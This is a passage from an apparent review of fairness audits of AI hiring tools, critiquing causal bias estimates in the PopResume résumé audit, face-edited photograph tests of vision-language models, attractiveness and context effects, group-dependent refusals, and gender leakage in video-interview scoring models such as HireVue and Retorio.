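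A likely reason is that too few men have women's names. To estimate the direct effect, the method must compare men and women in the same name category, but most people's first names match their gender. A few unusual résumés therefore carry very large weights. Zhang and colleagues warn that such weights can make the variance very large, and they propose rescaling the weights to average one. The direct and indirect effects must add up to a total that can be estimated precisely, so an error that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. This may explain some of the six cases of apparent cancellation.

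The confidence intervals fit this explanation. For GPT-4o-mini and nurses, the interval is 0.27 points wide for the total effect of gender and 1.32 points wide for the direct effect. For race, which surnames reveal less reliably, the interval for the direct effect is only 0.25 points wide.

The sum of the direct and proxy effects is more trustworthy than either effect alone, at least for text. For software developers, the sum is −1.57, −1.65, −1.66 and −2.06 in the four language models, so all four favoured women's names by a similar amount, though part of this may reflect differences in education that the three levels conceal. This agrees with the preference for women in most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested. The preference does not hold for every job, since the sum for accountants ranges from −0.96 with Gemini to +2.50 with Mistral.

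The researchers could also have tested names without the estimator. Since rules generate the résumés, the researchers could have regenerated each one with a first name drawn for the other gender and compared the scores. That would be a paired test on profiles with realistic qualifications. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also tests qualifications and names separately. Different required qualifications had measurably different effects on the score in 39 of its 56 combinations of job and model. Its researchers then gave each résumé 80 Indian names and found no significant link between surname category and score, though the scores of individual versions sometimes diverged sharply.

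Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their estimates against a known answer. They suggest building models with a bias inserted along one route and testing whether the method recovers it. *LIBERTy* (2026) comes close to providing suitable data. Its synthetic personal statements are generated from a known causal diagram in which gender affects the hiring label only through variables such as education and work experience.

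### Adding a photograph

Yu and colleagues compared the same résumé images with and without a photograph and reported a noticeably larger direct effect with the photograph in 8 of 20 pairs. They concluded that photographs make gender and race easier for a model to infer and use.

Part of this result follows from how the auditors classify the inputs. The photograph is a mediator, because it depends on gender and affects the score, but they don't list it as a qualification or a proxy. The method therefore counts its influence as a direct effect. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives visual features and first names as examples of proxies. If the auditors had classified the photograph as a proxy, its influence would have appeared in the proxy effect, and the scores would have been the same.

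The total effect does not depend on this choice. Since the résumés are otherwise identical, the change in the total effect shows how much the photograph changed the gap.

| Model, occupation and attribute | Total, no photograph | Total, photograph | Direct, no photograph | Direct, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 8B, construction labourers, gender | +0.07 | +7.16 | +0.14 | +7.36 |
| GPT-4o, construction labourers, gender | −0.48 | +0.60 | +0.02 | +1.16 |
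| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants, gender | +0.49 | +0.84 | +0.11 | +1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, teachers, gender | +0.24 | +0.23 | +2.45 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o, nurses, race | −0.07 | −0.52 | +0.01 | −0.43 |

Photographs had by far their largest effect in the audit on InternVL2's scores for construction labourers. The model scored women and men almost equally without photographs, but men gained 7 points when photographs were added. The direct effect rose by almost the same amount, as expected if the photographs caused the gain.

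In other cases the two measures diverge. Adding photographs did not change Gemini's total effect for teachers, but its direct effect fell from +2.45 to −0.13 and its proxy effect rose from −2.14 to +0.28. Gemini may have relied less on names when it also had photographs, but an unstable estimate is at least as likely, because the interval around the direct effect without photographs is wide (0.35 to 4.48). The size of the direct effect for gender increased in 12 of the 20 pairs and decreased in 8, so the 8 reported increases show only part of the results.

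The totals are more regular. For gender, photographs shifted the gap towards men in 15 of the 20 pairs, by less than half a point in all but two of those. For race, they shifted it towards non-white applicants in 17 of the 20, including all five occupations for GPT-4o, where the shift was 0.40 to 0.61 points.

Gender and race alone may not explain these shifts. Yu and colleagues note that the image generator may have varied hairstyles, glasses or other features that their instructions did not control. If it gave women and men different expressions or made one group look older, that could have affected a model's output. The formal dress is also unusual for a construction labourer, and the combination of clothing and gender may have affected InternVL2's output.

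### Names and states as proxies

PopResume contains fewer proxies than real applications do. Its résumés have no hobbies, volunteering or skills section, and the job duties for women and men come from the same pools. They therefore lack the gendered wording that classifiers find in real résumés, so the audit does not capture any bias that wording would trigger.

PopResume assigns first names by sex and age alone, so they reveal nothing about race beyond what age does. A Black woman and a white woman born in the same year are equally likely to get any given first name. Only their surnames can distinguish them, and many common American surnames belong to large numbers of both Black and white people. Other audits choose first names that suggest race as well as gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and *Measuring Validity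 in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses the 100 most popular names in each of four groups, such as Jamal Jefferson for a Black man. PopResume therefore probably understates how much a full name reveals about race.

The dataset preserves the real-world link between demographics and qualifications, but its names are unrelated to education once sex, age and race are fixed. In reality, names also signal social class, which affects how long people stay at school.

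A name only partly indicates a person's identity. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) points out that an identity inferred from a name can be checked only against what the person says about themselves. It also notes that some names reveal little, such as the many Chinese names that lose any association with gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

PopResume résumés give only a US state as the address. A street or postcode can reveal far more about race, because neighbourhoods within a city differ much more in their racial make-up than most states do. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) studies housing searches in four US cities, comparing a racial group's share of a neighbourhood's residents with how often language models recommend the neighbourhood to people from that group. An audit that uses only states cannot detect whether a model responds to the racial make-up of neighbourhoods.

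The estimated "name and address" proxy effect may be an effect of names alone, with even the state playing no part. The dataset's documentation lists three name categories as the grouped proxies that the estimator uses. It classes region as a confounder and state as either a proxy or a confounder, and adjusting for region removes most of what state could contribute.

The method also requires the order of the mediators to be known. Zhang and colleagues show that the split between two sets of mediators can be calculated only when the sets are related in certain ways. The PopResume formulas assume that proxies can influence qualifications but not the reverse. This assumption is reasonable for names, but people often move to another state to study or work, so their education and experience can determine their address.

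### Employees in place of applicants

Everyone in PopResume already works in the occupation for which the model scores them, so the documentation describes the whole pool as qualified. The audit therefore cannot show whether a model rejects unqualified people, or whether missing qualifications lower its scores less for one group than another.

Using employees also weakens the causal interpretation. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, examine an assumption behind most methods of this type: if the men in a dataset had been born women, they would on average have had similar characteristics to the women in it. This is plausible for a whole population, because sex at birth is close to random. It usually fails once people have been selected by something related to both sex and qualifications, as employees have. Some male software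 developers might never have entered the field if they had been born women, and the women who did enter may be unusually determined or able.

Fawkes and colleagues found a clear violation in Adult, a dataset of US census records often used to test fairness methods. It includes only people who met fixed conditions, such as having worked some hours and earned more than $100, and more men than women met them. They prove that, for such data, no causal model of the usual kind can correctly answer "what if this person had been born the other sex?" PopResume's selection by current occupation raises the same concern.

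For race, they reject the assumption even for a whole population, because a child's race is related from birth to the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adjusting for age and region does not remove those differences. The total effect of race in PopResume is therefore better read as an adjusted difference between groups of employees than as the effect of changing someone's race.

This objection applies less to the effect of names, because the researchers drew the names at random from known distributions. No hidden trait of the employees can therefore explain why a model scores one name higher than another.

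### Whether education and experience are legitimate

Yu and colleagues treat differences that come through education and experience as permissible, by analogy with business necessity, a legal defence for job-related requirements. They say that this is a normative choice and that auditors can group the variables differently.

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if gender or race influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In their example, graduate admissions at Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied more often to competitive departments, but a slightly higher rate after adjustment for department. People who regard the choice of department as free will accept it as resolving, but they may not if they think women were steered towards those departments. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it is generally impossible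 to determine from statistics on gender, features, scores and outcomes whether discrimination remains, because different causal relationships can produce the same data.

The same choice determines how to read Llama's scores for software developers, where qualifications favoured men by 2.76 points. An auditor who accepts experience as a resolving variable will treat that gap as justified, while one who attributes women's shorter careers to unpaid childcare or hostile workplaces may count some of it as harm. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) makes a similar point about home address, which can be a justified or unjustified route depending, for instance, on whether the job requires someone to live nearby. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) argues that auditors may also need to separate differences due to an acceptable confounder from those due to an unacceptable one,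 but PopResume adjusts for its confounders, age and region, together.

*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) objects to the causal diagram itself. An arrow from sex to career choice implies that sex exists apart from such choices and would be the same without them. The paper argues that social roles and expectations are part of what makes sex a social category, so there may be no separate cause whose effects an auditor could divide into routes. An auditor who accepts this can still measure how a name or a year of experience changes a model's score, but cannot call the results parts of "the effect of gender".

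Even a legitimate qualification can receive too much weight, as in the robotics club example. *Mind the Gap* (2024) requires the sensitive attribute's effect on the predicted score to match its effect on the real outcome, even along a permitted route. PopResume has no record of job performance, so it can show how many points a model awards for experience but not whether that number is right.

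## Changing only the face in tests of vision-language models

The photographs in *PopResume* show different invented people, who may differ in more than gender and race. Photographs of real applicants have the same problem, because they also differ in clothing, background, expression and lighting. If the women in a set of photographs smile more often than the men, and a model scores smiling people higher, an audit will show a preference for women.

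Vision-language models respond to details such as background, lighting and framing. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) had an image editor change these features in synthetic portraits of job candidates and in pictures of products, houses and hotels, while keeping the person or object the same. Across the four kinds of picture, the edits significantly changed which one the models chose. Making the competing pictures' settings more alike reduced the effect but did not remove it.

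Researchers can avoid much of this problem with a counterfactual test that changes only the face in the photograph.

### Describing, guessing and deciding

Such a test shows different things depending on the model's task. If the model describes the person as a Black woman, it can detect race and gender from the photograph, much as a probe detects them from a face embedding. If it labels her a nurse rather than a doctor, it has a stereotype about jobs. The test shows that her face changed a hiring decision only if the model recommends a lower salary for her than for a man with the same biography.

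A model may also refuse to name a trait that it associates with particular jobs. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from OpenAI and Google to make 1,002 AI-generated faces look Hispanic, Black, white or Asian, and either gay or straight. Classifiers could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so the image models had drawn them differently. Yet when the researchers asked whether a person in a photograph was gay, both models consistently refused to answer.

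The researchers then gave the edited pictures to models from both companies, without mentioning the edits, and had them write short character sketches. Jobs in fashion and theatre appeared more often in sketches of the "gay" versions, and nursing appeared more often in sketches of the "straight" versions of women. No model decided whom to hire, so the sketches show only patterns in the models' guesses about occupation. Still, an employer cannot take a model's refusal to name a trait as proof that the trait has no effect on its scores.

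### How the faces are edited and checked

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 real photographs, eight each of CEOs, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks. They used Google's image editor to make ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman from each of five groups: white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern. They instructed the editor to keep the background, clothing, pose, lighting, expression and approximate age, but allowed it to change the hair where the new face would otherwise look unnatural.

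To check the 480 images, the researchers used software to locate the face and measured how much the versions differed inside and outside it. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside, so the changes were mostly confined to the face. The researchers also had GPT-4o classify a subset of the images, and its answers matched the intended gender every time and the intended race 97.9% of the time.

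### Choosing between two faces

In the first test, the researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph. They asked which person seemed likely to have the higher income, which seemed better educated, and which the model would feel more comfortable asking for directions. They presented each pair in both orders and kept it only if the model chose the same version both times.

The models tended to choose men for income and women for directions. On income, white men often won, while Black women often lost to almost every other group. The table shows how often the more favoured group won, averaged over all 45 pairings of the ten groups. Random answers would give less than 60%.

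| Question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3.2 90B | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| Better educated | 92% | 89% | 68% | 75% |
| More comfortable to approach | 68% | 72% | 76% | 79% |

These figures do not show how the models would treat applicants. The prompt asked how people in society might judge others, even if those judgments were stereotyped, so a model that has learned the stereotypes but never uses them to assess applicants should give the same answers. Forcing a choice also makes a slightly preferred face win almost every time, as it does with paired résumés.

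In a second test, the researchers showed the models one photograph at a time and asked them to choose a salary bracket and a level of education, this time without mentioning stereotypes. The models generally put men in higher salary brackets than women, and white people in higher brackets than most other groups. But when the researchers resampled the source photographs to estimate the uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question for gender, and in four of eight for race.

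Chen and colleagues also report Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each group's distribution of answers with the overall distribution. Its intervals excluded zero in all eight combinations. This is weak evidence that the groups' answers differ, because the measure cannot be negative and random variation alone makes it positive.

The same measure gives some idea of how much uncontrolled photographs can mislead. For Gemini's salary answers about Black people, it was 19.4 on VisBias, a set of real photographs with varied settings, and 3.9 on the edited photographs. For Middle Eastern people, the values were 25.8 and 2.1. Some of the difference may come from the people in the two sets rather than their surroundings. For education, answers about three of the five racial groups diverged more on the edited photographs than on VisBias. These groups were Black people (4.9 on the edited photographs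 and 2.5 on VisBias), Latino people and Middle Eastern people.

### Recommending a salary

The third test comes closest to hiring. Chen and colleagues told the model it was a hiring manager and asked it to recommend an annual salary from a job title, a short biography and an edited portrait. For each of the six jobs, they combined 50 biographies with 80 portraits, for 24,000 combinations in all. The biographies for four of the jobs came from De-Arteaga and colleagues' collection, and GPT-4o wrote those for CEOs and cooks. All the biographies had neutral pronouns and no real names.

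| Model | Jobs with a significant race effect | Jobs with a significant gender effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

With 18 tests for each trait, about one would be significant by chance. Ten were significant for race, which is good evidence that faces affected recommended pay in at least some models. Three were significant for gender, which is much weaker evidence. The direction of the effects varied between models and jobs. Some models recommended much lower pay for CEOs who did not look white, but only Llama's race effect for CEOs was statistically significant. A few very high salaries can also distort the averages.

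Even the race results may be less certain than they appear. Each edited portrait appears with 50 biographies, so if the editing made one face look tired, that could affect 50 salaries. The significance tests treated each combination of biography and source photograph as independent, although each job had only eight source photographs.

### Questions that state the qualifications

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight vision-language models the same questions about each of 1,505 unedited photographs of different people. Of the 21 multiple-choice questions on hiring, 15 include the evidence needed to answer. In one, the candidate has the experience and qualifications to be a pilot, and the model must decide whether to invite them to an interview. The correct answer is "yes", whatever the face looks like. The other six are about something no photograph can show, such as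 whether a healthcare worker is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor, so the correct answer is "cannot tell".

Four of the models answered at least 95% of the hiring questions correctly, but Llama 3.2 Vision answered only 54% correctly. On questions across hiring, law and healthcare about roles and conditions that a face cannot reveal, it chose a label 99% of the time. It did so at almost the same rate for every group, so comparing groups alone would not have revealed the problem.

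When unfavourable answers are rare, a gap can look large or small depending on whether one compares the rates of receiving an unfavourable answer or of avoiding one. Qwen3-VL gave unfavourable answers to hiring questions 1.4% of the time for men and 0.3% for women. Khazaie and colleagues point out that the men's rate is 4.8 times the women's. But men avoided an unfavourable answer 98.6% of the time and women 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, far above the four-fifths benchmark. The researchers report no confidence intervals or significance tests. The pictures of men and women also show different people, so expression or picture quality could explain some of the gap.

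The models also wrote free-text answers about hiring, and a language model used as a judge flagged 16.9% of these answers as biased. It flagged a higher share of answers about men (18.6%) than women (15.1%), and about people aged 60 or over (21.5%) than people under 30 (15.8%). One prompt was a question about what concerns a recruiter might have about the person, which may have encouraged comments on appearance.

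### Attractiveness

Faces also differ in attractiveness, which can affect a model's answers even when gender and race stay the same. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of 462 people in identical clothing with neutral expressions, each with and without a beauty filter from a selfie app. Human raters found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter, and the filter did not significantly change how they perceived gender or race.

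Seven vision-language models judged each face by choosing one word from each of 91 pairs, such as "confident" and "insecure". The filter significantly changed the answers for 83.8% of the pairs on average, according to the paper's detailed results (its abstract gives 86.2%). For the 33 pairs that contrast a good trait with a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and the change nearly always favoured the filtered face. Psychologists call this a halo effect, meaning that one good impression raises judgments of unrelated qualities.

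These percentages measure how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. With 462 people and 12 answers per picture, even a small shift could be significant. The models also had no neutral option and made no hiring decisions.

The filter had a stronger effect on women's photographs than on men's in all seven models. In five of them, it also increased the differences between the answers for women and men. If a hiring model behaved the same way, the penalty or advantage for a woman would depend on how she looked, and the average gap between women and men would not show this.

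### How a picture changes the reading of a résumé

In *Blinded by Context*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) kept the face constant and changed its surroundings. They had GPT-4o write average and weak résumés for three jobs at a fictional start-up. Vision-language models then rated each applicant on ten questions, using either the résumé alone or the résumé and a synthetic social media picture. The pictures showed people of six race and gender combinations in 25 settings, and all the faces were meant to be good-looking.

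The table shows how much the total of the ten ratings changed when the model also received a picture.

| Model | Office portrait | At a whiteboard | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.9 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | +4.3 | +4.0 | +3.9 | +3.8 |

LLaVA gave much higher ratings with any of these pictures, while GPT-4o's ratings changed mainly with professional settings. The same person with the same résumé received about two points more when pictured in an office than in a kitchen. Silent five-second videos of a synthetic white man also raised GPT-4o-mini's total score by 2.0 to 2.5 points with each of three backgrounds.

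Kim and colleagues count a change in a model's ratings as a halo effect only if a statistical test attributes all of it to irrelevant information. They measure irrelevance by how little the model's written explanation resembles the résumé. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no halo effect by this test, although every picture raised its ratings. A model's explanation may not reveal what influenced its score, so the change in ratings is better evidence than the test.

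Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini showed a halo effect on the education ratings. A résumé states a degree plainly, so a photograph may affect this rating less than it affects ratings of communication or experience.

Kim and colleagues also compared demographic groups in three smaller models. LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored men higher than women, by 0.13 points among Asian applicants and 0.8 points among white applicants. Qwen2-VL 7B gave Black applicants higher scores than the other groups.

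### Refusals

Some models refuse to answer questions about a person's photograph, and may refuse more often for some groups than others. In *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six vision-language models, Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group.

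Unequal refusals can create a gap in hiring. Suppose a model would invite half of the applicants in every group but refuses at Qwen2-VL's rates, and the employer's software treats a refusal as a rejection. The model would then invite 24.6% of Asian applicants and 32.3% of Black applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.76.

Refusals can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a model would invite 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, but refuses to assess 33 of the Black applicants it would have turned down. An auditor who discards refusals will count 40 invitations among the remaining 67 Black applicants, which is about 60%, the same rate as for white applicants. Auditors therefore need to report refusals by group and count them as the employer's software would.

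Chen and colleagues discarded 19% of their paired comparisons, mostly because the models refused to answer. For the question about asking for directions, they discarded 35%, and the proportion they could keep differed by about 11% between racial groups. The results for that question therefore cover only the comparisons the models answered.

Refusals may also explain GPT-5.2's low accuracy on the hiring questions in *FairLens*. The model answered only 67.4% correctly, while a program that always gave the answer most favourable to the candidate would have scored 71%. GPT-5.2 rarely attached unsupported labels to people, so many of its errors probably came from questions that stated the candidate's qualifications. On those questions, a refusal and a "no" both count as errors, but only the "no" counts as unfavourable treatment.

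A model may refuse a request once and comply when it is repeated, as OpenAI's model sometimes did when Datta and colleagues sent each editing request five times. It refused more often for "gay" than for "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic than for Black and white.

Researchers can avoid refusals by changing the task. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests that present the photograph as information about the user and ask for something unrelated to the person, such as a story. None of the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused. But bias in a story is even less relevant to hiring decisions than bias in a guess about someone's job.

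### Errors from image editing

An image editor may change more than it is told to. Chen and colleagues found that 12.1% of their edited faces had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph. Excluding these faces made little difference to the results for the question about asking for directions, but the researchers did not report the same check for salaries.

Changing the face while keeping the body can also create a mismatch, such as a woman's face on a man's body. The gender gap in salary brackets was about a third wider when the new face did not match the original person's gender (0.148) than when it did (0.112). A gap remained in the matching photographs, so the mismatch does not explain the whole effect.

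The models' individual answers varied even when the face stayed the same. When the researchers flipped photographs left to right, the models chose the same salary bracket only 82% of the time. The differences between groups, however, did not change significantly, which suggests that most of these errors averaged out.

As a stronger check, Chen and colleagues repeated the edits with a different image editor, from OpenAI, using two source photographs for each job, and compared the direction of the salary gaps job by job. GPT-5's gender gaps and Gemini's race gaps always had the same direction with both editors. In the other four combinations of model and trait, the directions matched only half the time, as expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the overall pattern does not depend on the editor, but these results give that claim little support. With so few photographs, random variation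 could also account for the disagreement.

Image-editing tools may also add stereotypes. Datta and colleagues' classifiers distinguished "Hispanic" from "white" versions with 99.8% accuracy. On its own, this is weak evidence of stereotyping, because the tool was asked to change how the person looked. The differences between "gay" and "straight" versions are stronger evidence, since sexual orientation has no fixed visible sign and the tool had to add one.

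Unintended changes in attractiveness may be the hardest error to rule out. If an editor smooths the skin of one group more than another, a model may respond to the smoother skin, as Gulati and colleagues' models did to the beauty filter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have altered features such as perceived age. Having people rate the age and attractiveness of every version would show whether the groups still matched.

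### From a face to a full application

A model's judgment based on a face alone is a poor guide to the outcome of screening, because recruiters usually have applicants' work history too. When the model has only a photograph, even a weak association can determine its answer. In most of the *PopResume* comparisons, adding a photograph to a full résumé barely changed the gender gap.

Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Gender strongly affected the forced choices about income, but had little detectable effect on salaries once the model also received a biography. The tests also differed in that the model had to answer about society's stereotypes in one and give a number in the other. To measure how much the text matters, researchers would have to ask for the same decision with the face alone, the face and a short biography, and the face and a full résumé.

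A photograph can affect a model's ratings even when the model has plenty of text. Kim and colleagues' models had a complete résumé and still changed their ratings when a picture showed the applicant in an office. A hiring model that an employer trains on biased labels may rely on faces much more than these general-purpose models do. The model in FairCVtest did so even though it had complete and accurate form data.

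## Video interviews with real people

Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, used recorded video interviews to test whether a hiring model picks up gender and whether that affects its shortlist. In a synthetic profile, researchers can set how biased the labels are and which inputs reveal gender. They can't do this with a recorded interview, because the words, voice and face all come from one real person whose true merit is unknown.

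### The interviews and their ratings

The researchers recruited 733 people, mostly students in the later years of a degree, through universities and the website Prolific. Each person did a mock interview for a generic team-leader role, answering six questions in videos of one to three minutes, and received about $7 to $10.

Research assistants with an hour or two of training then rated, on five-point scales, whether they would recommend hiring each person and whether that person would do the job well. At least three assistants, and usually four, rated each interview, and their average rating became the label. Agreement between raters was moderate, and the ratings correlated only weakly with tests of general mental ability (0.15) and verbal ability (0.22), so the label is at best the raters' impression of merit.

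The sample contained 465 women, 262 men and six non-binary people, who were too few to analyse. The researchers dropped 203 women to leave two groups of 262 with almost the same average rating. The experiment therefore resembles the Neutral scenario in FairCVtest, where the labels have no gender gap, and cannot show how a model would pass on biased ratings. Equal averages also don't prove that the raters were fair, because they would hide a bias against the women if the women had interviewed better than the men.

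### Words, voice and face compared

Software extracted three sets of features from the videos:

- about 5,650 verbal features, which record how often a person used particular words, phrases and categories of word
- 125 vocal features, such as loudness and small irregularities in the voice
- 250 visual features, including 20 facial muscle movements, the size of the face in the picture, and movement of the head and upper body

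Booth and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on each set and on all three combined, a form of early fusion. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts people in the same order as the raters and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Selection rates are for the top 10%, about 52 people. The figures are averages over 100 rounds of training.

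| Input | Rank correlation with ratings | AUROC for predicting gender | Correlation for women minus men | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

All three modalities leaked gender. Voice revealed it almost perfectly, as expected from the difference in pitch, but the voice model's shortlist was no more uneven than the word model's. These results from real people match FairCVtest's synthetic result with fair labels, where gender was detectable in the model but the scores hardly differed.

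Booth and colleagues conclude that combining modalities barely improves accuracy and makes the model less fair than using words alone. The evidence for lower fairness is weak, because ratios of 0.87 and 0.76 differ by only about two people on a shortlist of 52. If the 52 were drawn at random from 262 men and 262 women, the average ratio would be 0.82, and about three draws in ten would give 0.76 or less. The 100 rounds do not strengthen the evidence, because they all use the same 524 people. Booth and colleagues call the variation between rounds a lower bound on the variation other studies would find.

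The visual model's ratio of 0.52 is harder to attribute to chance. It corresponds to about 34 people of one gender and 18 of the other, and only about 3% of random draws would be that uneven. The ratio does not show which gender fared worse. The model's interview scores were also inaccurate, so a small gender-related shift in them could move many people on or off the shortlist.

Each version of the model matched the raters' ranking more closely for women than for men. None of these gaps is statistically significant with groups of this size, according to a standard test for comparing two correlations. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier study by Muralidhar and others of hospitality interviews, in which predictions were more accurate for men.

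### Removing the features that predict gender

Booth and colleagues tried two ways of hiding gender. The first, gender-norming, rescales each feature separately for men and women, so that a woman's pitch counts as high or low only relative to other women's. It lowered the AUROC for gender from 0.99 to 0.69 for voice and from 0.79 to 0.58 for face and movement. But it raised the AUROC for words from 0.73 to 0.99.

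Gender-norming, which rescales word use separately for women and men, can reveal an applicant's gender, probably because most people never say most words. Suppose women use a word slightly more often than men. Before rescaling, everyone who never says it has a value of zero. Afterwards, the women who never say it might all have −0.4 and the men −0.3, so a single threshold separates them. Gender-norming also requires knowing every applicant's gender, and the researchers note that US law has prohibited this kind of adjustment to test scores since 1991.

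The second way was to delete features. The researchers trained a model to predict gender, removed the ten features it relied on most, and repeated this until its accuracy was close to chance.

| Input after deletion | Features left | Rank correlation with ratings | AUROC for predicting gender | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | about 3,760 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Voice | about 8 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
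| Face and movement | about 0 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| All three | about 3,768 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Booth and colleagues prefer the last version, which had no accuracy gap between women and men. It relies almost entirely on words, since only about eight of its features come from the voice and practically none from the face. Hiding gender reduced the correlation between its predictions and the ratings from 0.46 to 0.38. The voice model lost more than two thirds of its accuracy when gender was hidden, so most of the vocal information that helped it predict the ratings also revealed gender.

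The visual model's ratio rose from 0.52 to 0.80, close to the roughly 0.82 that random selection gives. With almost no features left, a model selects people more or less at random, so the higher ratio isn't evidence that it assessed applicants better.

### Later studies of real applicants

*FairSSL* (2025) still cites the experiment as evidence that extra modalities reduce fairness in video interviews, but does not repeat it. Larger studies with real applicants have since addressed different questions. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Interviews led by AI produced 12% more job offers. But human recruiters evaluated every interview and made the decisions, so the study did not test automated scoring.

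Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) describes an analysis of 4 million applications handled by one AI screening tool. For many job postings, the tool recommended white candidates at higher rates than Black and Asian candidates. This is much stronger evidence of gaps in real hiring than any mock interview provides. But the tool sorted applications rather than video recordings, and the difference in recommendation rates does not show how much of the gap comes from proxies and how much from qualifications.

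Real ratings may also be less balanced than the matched ratings in the 2021 experiment. *To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (2019), a study of human bias in video-interview assessment, found that demographic characteristics had a non-negligible influence on models of this kind, although they were barely related to the behaviour the interviews were meant to measure. The gender information in a voice would help a model predict such unbalanced ratings.

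### HireVue's withdrawal of facial analysis

HireVue, a US company that sells video interviews, used to score applicants partly on their facial expressions. In January 2021, the company announced in *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021) that it had decided to stop. It had already dropped the feature in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. HireVue said it stopped because language analysis had become better at prediction, so visual analysis "no longer significantly added value".

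The company was also under pressure. A year before the announcement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. EPIC (2021) reports that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry when it announced the change.

The stated reason is plausible, because adding voice and face to words raised the correlation by only 0.01 in the 2021 experiment. But dropping facial analysis does little to hide gender if the system still analyzes the voice. WIRED's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still using intonation, and Booth and colleagues' model identified gender almost perfectly from vocal features.

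HireVue released an outside audit with the announcement, in which O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditor examined one assessment, for people early in their careers, which HireVue describes as representative. Assessments for other jobs may have different questions and training data, so the finding is weak evidence about them.

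### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Other companies continued to analyse appearance. In 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) tested software from Retorio, a Munich start-up. The software rated people in videos on five personality traits, including conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and be easily upset). Retorio advertised its profiles as independent of gender, age and ethnicity.

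BR ran what amounts to a series of counterfactual tests. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* describes the results:

| Person in the video | Change | Effect on the personality scores |
|---|---|---|
| White actress | Glasses | Less conscientious |
| White actress | Headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| Black woman | Darker picture | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
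| Asian man | Bookshelf or art in the background | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

Changing the sound had little effect, even though the software was supposed to take it into account. Retorio replied that such factors also count in an ordinary job interview. That may be true of human interviewers, but it is hard to reconcile with selling the product as a way to remove bias. A bookshelf is also not a reliable sign of how conscientious someone is at work.

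The tests show that the scores depended on irrelevant details, but they are weaker evidence of discrimination against a group. A headscarf can signal religion, but here it improved the score. Darkening a Black woman's video shows an effect of lighting, and finding out whether that effect depended on race would require darkening white people's videos too. The software produced personality scores, so it is unknown how much they would have changed an employer's shortlist.

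### Errors in the transcript

A system that ignores faces and voices still has to turn speech into text before it can score the words. If the speech recogniser makes more mistakes for one group, that group's answers look worse in the transcripts the system scores.

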